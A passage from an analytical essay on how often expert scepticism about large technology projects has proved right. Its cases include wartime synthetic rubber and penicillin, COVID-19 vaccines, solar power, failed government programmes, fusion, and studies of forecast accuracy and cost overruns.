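German and Soviet factories had been making synthetic rubber for years by early 1942, when Japan conquered South-East Asia and cut off about 97 per cent of America's natural rubber. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, puts American consumption in 1941 at 781,259 long tons (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). The stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,152 long tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate.

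Jesse Jones, the most powerful doubter, had questioned whether the country needed synthetic rubber plants at all. He controlled the government's main lending agency. In February 1941 he cancelled a programme based on a plan by Standard Oil of New Jersey, because he did not want to waste public money on expensive plants. His office claimed that the government had enough natural rubber for three years. In May the government ordered plants able to make 40,000 long tons a year, according to Hucks (1947), an official of the rubber programme. In the first half of 1942 it raised the figure to 805,000.

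That summer Roosevelt asked the financier Bernard Baruch and two scientists, James Conant and Karl Compton, to review the plan. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, judged every process technically sound but saw "grave uncertainty as to time". If builders kept to the schedule, the plants would make 400,000 tons of Buna S, the main synthetic rubber for tyres, in 1943. A four-month delay would cut that to below 200,000 tons, too little for the armed forces. The committee advised the government to stop changing the plan and "bull the present program through". It also recommended petrol rationing and a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour to save the tyres already on the road.

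The plants made 182,259 tons of Buna S in 1943. The Polymer Science Learning Center puts output at 3,721 tons in 1942, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945, a 200-fold rise in three years. (ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) has 3,271 for 1942, probably because someone swapped two digits.) By 1945 the country's output of synthetic rubber almost matched its prewar use of natural rubber.

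So the committee's pessimistic forecast for 1943 was nearly right. The armed forces got through the year anyway, partly because the Allies put off the invasion of France until 1944. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1959), a study for the US Senate, concluded that the programme had failed by its own standards and that "the fortunate turn of world events" had saved the country. Field thinks the shortage itself made a successful invasion in 1943 nearly impossible.

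The bottleneck was butadiene, a gas that makes up three-quarters of Buna S. The rest is styrene, which American companies already produced. Nobody in the United States had made butadiene in large quantities, and at the time of Pearl Harbor nobody had started building a plant for it. Standard Oil planned to make it from petroleum, but the processes were new and complicated, and they needed some of the same materials and equipment as high-octane aviation fuel, which had higher priority.

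Butadiene can also be made from alcohol, which American distilleries could produce from surplus grain. The process was simpler, and other countries had already used it on a large scale. Alcohol plants supplied 82 per cent of the butadiene in 1943, and at their best they ran at more than twice their rated capacity. Most of the large petroleum plants started in 1944 and ran below their rated capacity. Solo thinks nearly all the spending on petroleum plants was wasted as far as the war was concerned. He also argues that governments should heavily discount even the best experts' schedules for complex new processes, and should prefer simple, proven ones when time is short.

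Standard Oil had good reason to favor petroleum, however. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* (1943) reports that the petroleum in a pound of Buna S cost a cent at most, while the corn needed to make a pound from alcohol cost 14 cents. Petroleum was the right choice for a peacetime industry, but in 1943 the country needed whichever process would be ready first.

By 1944 the bottleneck had shifted to natural rubber. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber for most products, and aircraft tyres could contain no synthetic rubber. Synthetic rubber piled up unused while the stock of natural rubber fell to 93,650 tons.

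Time described the programme as ten years of normal development compressed into two. Field rejects accounts of it as a miracle, and argues that buying more natural rubber before the war would have been much cheaper. He estimates that building the plants and running them for two years cost about $2.2 billion, slightly more than the Manhattan Project, while buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber would have cost $780 million. This probably understates the cost of stockpiling, because it assumes that Asian growers could have shipped another 1.34 million tons without a rise in price, when the United States imported only about a million tons in 1941, its best year. But Field is right that much of the delay was avoidable. The American government lost a year before it began to build the butadiene plants, and it did not take up a Soviet offer to share ten years' experience of making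 synthetic rubber.

### Penicillin's lost decade

In 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it. He named the active substance penicillin and published his findings the next year, but few people tried to turn it into a drug over the next decade. Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) blames the delay largely on scepticism and disagreement about penicillin's chemistry and its value as a treatment. Fleming himself thought penicillin suitable only for infections on the surface of the body.

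He had reasons for thinking so, since penicillin broke down easily and chemists who tried to extract it in the early 1930s lost it in the process. In 1939 a group at Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem. Their colleague Norman Heatley found that penicillin moves into a solvent when the liquid is acid, and back into water when the water is slightly alkaline. By moving it back and forth and keeping it cold, he could remove most of the impurities without destroying the drug. In May 1940 the group infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four. The four treated mice survived the night, and the untreated four died.

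The Oxford group's first patient, a policeman called Albert Alexander, began to recover in February 1941. Then the penicillin ran out, although the doctors had been extracting it from his urine for reuse, and he died. His improvement left no reasonable doubt that penicillin worked inside the body, but the Oxford mould produced only one or two units per millilitre of liquid. A single dose might be 100,000 units, which required at least 50 litres of culture.

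That summer Florey and Heatley took the mould to the United States, where a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, worked on fermentation. Andrew Moyer, a microbiologist there, added corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of making starch, and the yield rose about tenfold. The laboratory also searched for better moulds and found one on a rotting melon from a Peoria market, a variety of which gave about 250 units per millilitre. Researchers elsewhere exposed its descendants to X-rays and ultraviolet light and kept the most productive mutants, which gave about 500 units and then about 900.

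The mould naturally grows on the surface of a liquid, so early producers used huge numbers of bottles and shallow pans. Engineers replaced these with deep tanks, in which they stirred the liquid and blew sterile air through it so that the mould could grow throughout. This was difficult because one stray microbe could ruin a whole tank. John Smith, an executive at the chemical company Pfizer, complained that the mould was "as temperamental as an opera singer". But Pfizer had already used deep tanks to make other chemicals, and in March 1944 it opened a penicillin plant in Brooklyn with fourteen tanks of 7,500 gallons. Each tank held as much liquid as about 140,000 bottles filled to a depth at which the mould grew well.

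The American Chemical Society's history of penicillin gives total American production as 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. At 100,000 units per dose, production rose from about 210,000 doses to more than 68 million in two years.

Chemical synthesis was a large part of the wartime penicillin effort, but hundreds of chemists in Britain and the United States failed to find a practical method. Many chemists had expected synthesis to work, which would have left the owners of fermentation plants with useless tanks. Nobody achieved a deliberate, complete synthesis until 1957, and manufacturers still produce penicillin by fermentation.

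### Vaccines against COVID-19

In late June 2020 a group at McGill University asked 28 vaccine experts when a COVID-19 vaccine would be ready, and published the answers in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2020). Most of the experts were American or Canadian academics, with an average of 25 years' experience. The group asked each expert for a best guess, an earliest date and a latest date. The table compares the median answers with what happened.

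| Event | Median earliest date | Median best guess | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at greatest risk in the US or Canada can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2020 |
| The general public there can get one | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | April 2021 (all US adults) |

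The actual dates were one or two months earlier than even the median earliest dates. But these experts had expected a vaccine within about fifteen months, although the fastest new vaccine until then, against mumps, had taken about four years. They also put the chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit at about 40%. An error of five or six months is small for a forecast about an unprecedented project.

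On 2 December 2020, Britain authorised the vaccine developed by Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. The United States authorised it on 11 December and a vaccine from the American company Moderna a week later. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In these vaccines the protein is the spike, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells. The body's cells make the spike, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

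No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine before, but researchers had spent decades developing the components. In 1990, scientists injected mRNA into mice and found that the animals' muscles made the protein it encoded. Ordinary mRNA provokes inflammation, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of its chemical building blocks greatly reduces this. Because mRNA also breaks down quickly, the vaccines carry it in tiny particles of fat, similar to those in a drug for nerve damage that American regulators approved in 2018.

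The design of the vaccine's spike protein came from work on earlier coronaviruses. The spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and antibodies against the later shape give poor protection. In 2017, researchers studying MERS, a related disease, reported that two small changes to the protein hold it in its original shape. When Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus in January 2020, Moderna and its partners in the US government applied the same changes and settled on a design within days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

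The trials were as large as usual, or larger. Pfizer's enrolled more than 43,000 people and Moderna's about 30,000. Developers normally finish a small safety trial, analyse it and raise money before starting a larger one. In 2020 they planned the stages together and began each larger trial as soon as early safety data allowed, while regulators read results as they came in. Widespread infection also shortened the trials, because researchers have to wait until enough volunteers fall ill. Pfizer's main result was based on 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 95 per cent of cases.

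Governments also paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a trial failed, they would have to throw the doses away and lose the money, but patients would face no added risk. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent more than $10 billion and backed several types of vaccine in parallel. Some candidates elsewhere failed, including two that the drug company Merck abandoned in January 2021.

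Production and delivery still fell behind schedule. Pfizer cut its 2020 forecast from 100 million doses to 50 million, and American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December but reached about 3 million. A year later, people around the world had received about 9 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccines of all types.

### Solar power and the learning curve

People doubted that solar power would ever be cheap enough to matter, though not that the panels worked. Bell Laboratories had shown a practical silicon cell in 1954, and satellites soon used such cells. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, according to a 2024 report in *The Economist*.

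In fairness to the IEA, its projection described what would happen if governments kept their existing policies, and was not a forecast. But the IEA kept publishing projections in which yearly installations barely grew, while actual installations kept rising. By the end of 2024 the world had about 2,200 gigawatts of solar capacity. According to the research group Ember, countries installed 380 gigawatts in the first half of 2025, over one and a half times the total capacity the IEA had projected for the world by 2030. The full-year figure was roughly 650 gigawatts. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast a slight fall in installations for 2026, after China stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar plants.

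The price of solar panels has followed a learning curve, in which unit cost falls regularly as cumulative production grows. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, described this pattern in 1936. He found that the labour needed to build each aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Over the long run, the price of solar panels has also fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production.

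Suppose that solar panels cost $2 a watt when the world has 25 gigawatts, slightly more than it had in 2009. Growing to 1,600 gigawatts takes six doublings. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, so the predicted cost is $2 × 0.8⁶, or about 52 cents. The world reached about 1,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023. By then panels sold in bulk for less than 20 cents a watt, less than half the predicted cost, partly because Chinese factories were producing more than they could sell at a profit.

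Meng and colleagues (2021) compared such curves with experts' forecasts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took six energy technologies whose costs experts had already forecast, and calculated what simple models would have predicted from the data available at the time. They then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. Some models used cumulative production, as Wright did, and others assumed that costs fall steadily over time.

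The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to it. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread government policies and changes in the market had sped up progress. For 2030, the models projected lower costs than the experts did for technologies made of many small identical units, and higher costs for large one-off plants.

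A curve based on production also can't predict future costs unless future production is known. Anyone who had combined the correct curve with the IEA's projection would have expected panels to become cheaper much more slowly than they did. Cheaper panels led to more sales, which made panels cheaper again. Governments, notably those of Japan and Germany, started this cycle by subsidising buyers when solar power was still expensive, and Chinese manufacturers then expanded production enormously.

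### How much was new, and how long had it taken?

The cases seem more alike when each account starts at the point when people doubted the technology. The table adds the date when someone first showed that the technology, or its central idea, worked.

| Case | First shown to work | Early output | Later output |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aircraft | 1903 | 1,800 military planes (1938) | 96,318 (1944) |
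| Synthetic rubber for tyres | 1930s, in Germany | 3,721 long tons (1942) | 756,042 (1945) |
| Penicillin | 1940, in mice | 21 billion units (1943) | over 6,800 billion (1945) |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 1990, for mRNA in mice | about 3 million people vaccinated in the US (end of 2020) | about 9 billion doses of all types given worldwide (end of 2021) |
| Solar power | 1954 | 23 gigawatts in total (2009) | about 2,200 (2024) |

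The aircraft programme came closest to needing only money and organisation. The industry had known how to build aeroplanes for decades and other industries understood mass production, although combining the two took three years at Willow Run. The alcohol plants for synthetic rubber were similar. The petroleum plants needed new engineering, and most were not ready in the year for which the government had ordered them.

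Penicillin needed new science during the scale-up. More bottles would not have been enough at the Oxford yield, and no manager could have known in 1941 that a mould from a melon would help solve the problem. The research cost little compared with an aircraft factory. Solar power needed a long series of improvements in materials and manufacturing, but no single deadline or crash programme. Buyers and governments paid for these improvements over several decades.

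Most of the new science behind the vaccines came before the emergency. Scientists made them in less than a year, counting from January 2020, but the experiments with mRNA in mice were already thirty years old. Penicillin also took a long time to succeed, but for much of that time hardly anyone was working on it. Florey's group began in 1939 with little more than Fleming's mould and his paper, whereas the vaccine designers of 2020 relied directly on results published in 2005 and 2017.

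## How often have the sceptics been right?

Almost every project described so far worked in the end, so we cannot tell from these cases how much weight an expert's doubt deserves. For that we would need to know how often such dismissals have proved right, and nobody seems to have calculated this. The available evidence covers related questions, such as why some expensive programmes failed, how often technical progress jumps, and how old forecasts turned out.

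### What a list of famous mistakes leaves out

A collection of expert dismissals can mislead even if it includes some that were correct. Suppose experts dismiss 100 projects and 10 succeed anyway, but writers retell all 10 successes and only three of the 90 failures. A reader who knows only those 13 cases would infer that dismissals are wrong about 77 per cent of the time, and are therefore weak evidence, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

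The size of this error depends on how much more often writers retell successes than failures. In this example, they retell every success and one failure in thirty, so a success is thirty times as likely as a failure to reach the reader. The true odds are one success to nine failures, and multiplying by thirty gives the ten to three that the reader sees. Anyone who knew this factor could divide by it to recover the true odds, but nobody knows the factor for real anthologies.

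Even the true rate would not show whether the experts could tell which projects would work. We would also need to know how often the projects they expected to work succeeded. The table shows two hypothetical cases.

| Projects | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed them | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Experts backed them (possibility A) | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Experts backed them (possibility B) | 10 | 90 | 10% |

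Under possibility A, a project that experts dismiss is one-sixth as likely to succeed as one they back, so their dismissals are well worth heeding even though they were wrong ten times. Under possibility B, nine in ten ambitious projects fail whatever the experts think, so a dismissal doesn't help predict whether a project will succeed.

To fill in such a table with real cases, someone would have to collect the judgements before the results were known, record what each expert said could not be done and by what date, and follow every project. Some projects would still be impossible to score, because a dismissal can persuade sponsors to give up. If nobody attempted 50 of the 90 failures, ten of the remaining 50 projects succeeded, and the success rate doubles to 20 per cent. A count made in 1945 would have listed the uranium centrifuge as a failure, though it needed only a few more years of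 work.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *Not even wrong* that past mockery doesn't predict whether a technology will succeed or fail, and that doubters and enthusiasts both need a reason why it will or will not improve. He compares the Wrights' first aeroplane with the Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack of the early 1960s. Both looked like expensive toys. The Rocket Belt flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so for a half-hour flight the pilot would have had to carry nearly two tonnes of fuel. Engineers could work this out in 1962. People who dismissed the Rocket Belt as a means of transport were right, but anthologies of failed predictions leave them out.

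### Five programmes that fell short

Governments paid for all five programmes in the table, and none reached its main goal. The table includes only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that government backing and a large budget are not enough to ensure success. The five programmes failed for different reasons.

| Programme | Goal | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
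| Nuclear-powered aircraft, United States, 1946–61 | A military aircraft driven by a reactor | $1.04 billion spent | No prototype |
| Synthetic fuels, United States, 1980–86 | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992 | Up to $88 billion authorised, little of it spent | A handful of plants |
| Fifth Generation computers, Japan, 1982–92 | Computers that reason and understand ordinary language | Over $400 million spent | Research machines that industry did not adopt |
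| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence for military use | About $1 billion spent | Useful components, but no general machine intelligence |
| Human Brain Project, European Union, 2013–23 | A computer simulation of the human brain | About €600 million spent | Brain atlases and software, but no such simulation |

A reactor uses so little fuel that a nuclear bomber could have stayed in the air for days. Engineers planned to heat the air in its jet engines either by passing it through the reactor or by piping hot liquid metal from the reactor to the engines. But the crew would need very heavy shielding from the radiation. In the 1950s a converted bomber, powered by its ordinary engines, carried a small reactor on test flights, and its shielded crew compartment weighed about 12 tons.

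In September 1948 a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged nuclear flight feasible. *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the nuclear aircraft programme, gives the panel's estimate as 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. Another account gives about 15 years and "well in excess of one billion dollars". When President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, it had run jet engines on the ground with nuclear heat but had not built an aircraft. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that he told Congress a militarily useful aircraft was still a "very remote" possibility, and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars.

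The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, blamed unstable management. The programme's goals kept shifting between doing research and urgently building a weapon, and the Defense Department took more than two years to make one major decision. Contractors built facilities costing about $17 million that hardly anyone used. GAO was probably right that steadier goals would have saved money, but they would not have made the shield lighter. If Kennedy's figure was sound, the total would have come to about $2 billion, so the 1948 panel was not far wrong about the cost. By 1961, though, the aircraft was no longer worth that much, because missiles could reach the Soviet Union and tankers could refuel bombers in flight.

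Synthetic fuel failed on price alone. Germany had made petrol from coal during the Second World War, and South Africa was doing so in 1980, when Congress set up a corporation to finance American plants. Its planners expected oil prices to keep rising, but they began to fall in 1981 and collapsed in 1986, the year the corporation closed. A plant in North Dakota, built with about $1.5 billion in federally guaranteed loans, turned coal into gas, but its owners defaulted in 1985. Sceptics would have been right to doubt that the fuel would be profitable, but wrong to call the process unworkable.

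Japan's trade ministry had a harder technical problem with its Fifth Generation project. The project built computers with many processors working in parallel for logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine derives conclusions from them. The engineers came close to the lower of their speed targets, but the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write down as rules all the knowledge a person uses to understand a sentence. Ordinary computers also improved so fast that the specialised ones lost their advantage. In 1992 the ministry offered to give the project's software away.

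The United States began its Strategic Computing Initiative partly in response. DARPA, the military research agency, planned a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Each needed chips, computer vision and reasoning software to advance at the same time. In 1985 the vehicle drove about a kilometre at walking pace. Two years later it could manage some 20 kilometres an hour on a test road, but it still had trouble with shadows and changing light. DARPA then cut funding for machine intelligence and concentrated on faster computers. Doubts about the schedule were justified, but driverless vehicles did prove feasible, and in 2005 some finished a desert course in a DARPA contest.

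In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a working simulation of the human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union selected his Human Brain Project for a planned billion euros in funding. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott it, objecting to its management and its narrow aims. Many also thought a simulation was premature, because researchers had not measured most of the brain's connections or learned how the cells behave together, and faster computers could not supply those measurements. After an outside review, the project replaced its leadership and turned to building databases and software for other researchers. The critics were right, and they had made a specific objection in public before most of the money was spent.

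None of the five aims turned out to conflict with a law of nature. The sceptics were right about methods, prices and dates, and most of the dismissals in the earlier cases were also about these.

### Fusion, still undecided

People who doubted the dates predicted for fusion power have been right every time so far. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun does. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to release this energy under control within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

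Sceptics who doubted the physics of fusion are in a weaker position. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers carrying 2.05 megajoules at a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. By 2025 a similar shot had released 8.6 megajoules. However, the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the best result returned less than 3 per cent of the energy consumed. The experiments refuted the claim that a laboratory could not get more energy out of the fuel than it put in, but not the claim that a fusion power station is impractical.

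ITER, the largest fusion experiment, is under construction in France. In 2006 its partners planned to switch it on in 2016. Under a schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034, and the machine will not use the fuel needed for its main results until 2039. Private companies expect to be quicker. At the start of 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems was aiming to start its experimental reactor in 2027. Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

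Fusion's supporters say that the optimistic forecasts never got a fair test. In 1976 American planners drew up timetables for different budgets. The fastest would have produced a demonstration reactor around 1990, and the cheapest would never have produced one. Congress later let spending fall below even the cheapest plan. This is a reasonable defence of the physicists, but planners who misjudged how hard it was to confine the hot gas might well have misjudged the budget too.

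Any count of how often sceptics were right should record that they were right to doubt the predicted dates for fusion, and that its feasibility is still an open question. Excluding open questions would bias the count towards the optimists, because a success settles the question immediately, while a project that keeps failing can remain unresolved for seventy years.

### How often does progress jump?

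Since 2015, the research group AI Impacts (2015) has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. For each measure of performance, its researchers fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the data up to a given date. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate a new result represented.

Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a simple example. For decades, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new compound raised it from about 35 degrees above absolute zero to about 93. At the old rate, that 58-degree rise would have taken about 140 years. The new compound also disproved physicists' belief that the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 degrees.

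The researchers called a jump large if it was worth more than a century, and robust if it clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events qualified. They run from an Egyptian pyramid of about 2650 BC to the superconductor of 1987, and include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one such jump. (The summary by Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another, and the percentage uses 38.)

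AI Impacts calls the 32 per cent a "loose upper bound" on how often jumps occur in similar trends, because it deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain them. It also included a technology only if somebody suggested it, a quick check looked promising and the group could find usable data. The 32 per cent covers the whole recorded history of each trend, which is often centuries. In any single year, the average trend had about one chance in a thousand of a large, robust jump.

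How far ahead of the trend a jump is also depends on the curve fitted to earlier growth. Brunel's last ship, the *Great Eastern* of 1858, was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate. But the Royal Navy's ships, which the study used for comparison, had been growing faster and faster, and a curve that allows for this cuts the lead to 11 or 13 years. The jump in size did not benefit the owners, because the ship never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

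Penicillin caused no abrupt change in the trend of American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the previous trend in energy per kilogram, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. Abrupt progress and mistaken scepticism can therefore each occur without the other.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid choosing technologies that looked likely to jump by taking 50 from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology. He read mostly Wikipedia articles and judged whether each technology had ever advanced abruptly. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24 per cent of the 50 technologies), including those in aviation, radar and the transistor. He guessed that only a third of those 12 would pass the stricter test that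 AI Impacts used, which gave him an estimate of 8 per cent.

Sempere admits that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. His list includes perpetual-motion machines, under the heading of no probable jump, but it omits most failed inventions, because people seldom write the history of a technology that never worked. His 24 per cent is therefore a rough guide to how successful technologies developed, and is of little help in estimating how many projects succeed.

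### Overruns

Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades comparing the plans for large projects with the results. In 2002 he and two colleagues published a study of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. A later study of 245 large dams found that on average they cost almost twice their estimates and took 44 per cent longer to build than planned. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits.

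Average cost overruns vary widely by type of project. Nuclear power stations cost more than twice their estimates on average, while solar farms overran by about 1 per cent. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to repetition, since a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels and a nuclear station is usually close to a one-off. The MAUD Committee's estimate for the uranium plants was much less accurate than those for nuclear power stations, and was too low by a factor of more than forty.

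These figures support sceptics who say that a project will cost more or finish later than its promoters claim, but not those who say that it cannot be done, because most of the projects in the data were finished. Engineers also knew how to build a railway or a dam before they started. The data exclude projects that experts persuaded a government not to pursue.

### What became of old forecasts

Another approach is to check old predictions against what happened. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the year 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge the list, and they found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true on time. The most accurate predictions included the widespread use of computers in business, and the least accurate included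 human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant this literally. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83 per cent. If they thought the 100 predictions were likelier than that, they must have given each at least an 83 per cent chance. About 45 per cent came true, so a contemporary who doubted every item on the list would have been right more often than they were.

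Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked a wider sample of forecasts from 16 reports, all made at least ten years ahead. The team could establish the outcome for 435 forecasts. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1980 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1994 and 2006. The success rate for technology forecasts was 37 per cent. Across all subjects, it was 48 per cent for forecasts that extended numerical trends and 16 per cent for those that relied on expert opinion.

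Mullins concludes that forecasts are too early as often as they are too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study on which Mullins also worked, reached the same conclusion. But an error in years can only be calculated for an event that has happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis had no date for the event. The comparison therefore leaves out forecasts of technology that still does not exist, which include the most over-optimistic ones.

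Almost all the expert forecasts came from one study that RAND published in 1964. About two-thirds of the events it predicted had not happened at all. Those that did happen came about six years earlier, on average, than the experts had expected. An anthology of mistaken doubters would include only the forecasts that were too cautious and leave out those that were too optimistic.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest score. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and had army scientists grade each from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. The test was lenient, because a technology counted as having arrived if any country had demonstrated a finished system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally by 2020, and early arrival did not count as an error. They also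 dropped the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction.

Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright found a similar gap. About 80 per cent of the predictions in computing and communications were correct, compared with no more than half in other fields. He suggests that the steady fall in the cost of computing was already visible in 1967. On this evidence, sceptics would have been right more often about new vehicles than about new computers, although the Fifth Generation project was an exception.

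Kott and Perconti acknowledge a serious gap in their study, which did not count technologies that arrived without being predicted. Wrongly dismissing a technology is similar to failing to predict it. Their list includes a few real dismissals, such as a forecast that aircraft and ground vehicles would not carry laser weapons by 2020, but too few to estimate how often dismissals are right. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that such studies can teach us much. The old forecasts are often vague and rarely include probabilities, and nobody recorded how a simple guess would have done on the same questions.

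*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the closest thing to a test of sceptics. It compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, and specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else. If dismissals followed the same pattern, they would deserve about as little trust as promises. But the study did not measure how often experts are right when they call a project infeasible, because expecting ships to go on carrying the mail is different from saying that aeroplanes are impossible.

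## Why do experts misjudge large engineering efforts?

Most explanations of expert error come from people who were collecting errors, so they fit the cases those people chose. A fairer test also applies each explanation to other cases, including those in which experts' doubts proved right.

### Clarke's two failures

The best-known explanation comes from *Profiles of the Future* by Arthur C. Clarke, a science fiction writer and early campaigner for space travel. He published the book in 1962, drawing on essays he began in 1958 (Clarke Foundation, *Arthur C Clarke*). In what Clarke called a "failure of nerve", a doubter has "all the relevant facts" but cannot see that they lead to "an inescapable conclusion" (chapter reprinted in a blog post, Fabius Maximus, *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, 2017). In a "failure of imagination", a doubter has put the available facts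 together correctly, but "the really vital facts are still undiscovered" and he does not admit that they might exist (Fabius Maximus, *Arthur C. Clarke*, 2017).

A. W. Bickerton, a professor who wrote popular science, is a good example of the failure of nerve. He argued in 1926 that nothing could reach the Moon. At the speed needed to escape the Earth, a gram of matter has about 15,000 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. So the explosive could not even lift itself. But fuel does not have to escape. It can burn near the ground and pass its energy to something lighter, so on Bickerton's figures ten pounds of nitroglycerine could in principle send up one pound. Kerosene and liquid oxygen hold more energy per pound than nitroglycerine, as Robert Goddard and others had already pointed out. (Bickerton was apparently attacking a plan to use a giant gun, which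 really is impractical, but his argument would rule out rockets as well.)

Clarke also accused Simon Newcomb of lacking nerve, wrongly claiming that earlier writers had published all the basic facts of flight. The Wrights had to measure the lift of wings themselves, and nobody before them had explained how to control an aeroplane. Clarke also wrote that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics, and that was probably his real fault.

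The French philosopher Auguste Comte is a good example of the failure of imagination. He wrote in 1835 that we could never learn what the stars are made of. Within a few years of his death in 1857, astronomers were finding out with the spectroscope, which identifies elements by the colours of light they give off or absorb. Enrico Fermi also lacked a vital fact in early 1939, the number of neutrons that fission releases, but he does not fit because he knew that he lacked it and put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent.

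Clarke accepted that people could also imagine machines too far ahead of what engineers could build. The British mathematician Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers from about 1820, received £17,000 from the government and completed none of them. In 1842 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, told the government the work was "worthless". Clarke thought Babbage failed because engineers of the time could not make precise enough gears. But in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed one of Babbage's calculators with parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made, so money and management may have been the bigger obstacles.

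Clarke concluded from his cases that a distinguished but elderly scientist is "almost certainly right" when he says that something is possible, and "very probably wrong" when he says that it is impossible. But this is selection bias again, because Clarke had picked only cases in which the scientists were wrong. He also concluded that people will achieve anything theoretically possible "if it is desired greatly enough". No failure could refute this, since he could always reply that people didn't want the thing enough. He could say so even of the nuclear-powered aircraft, on which the United States spent fifteen years and a billion dollars without success.

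### Known methods and fixed budgets

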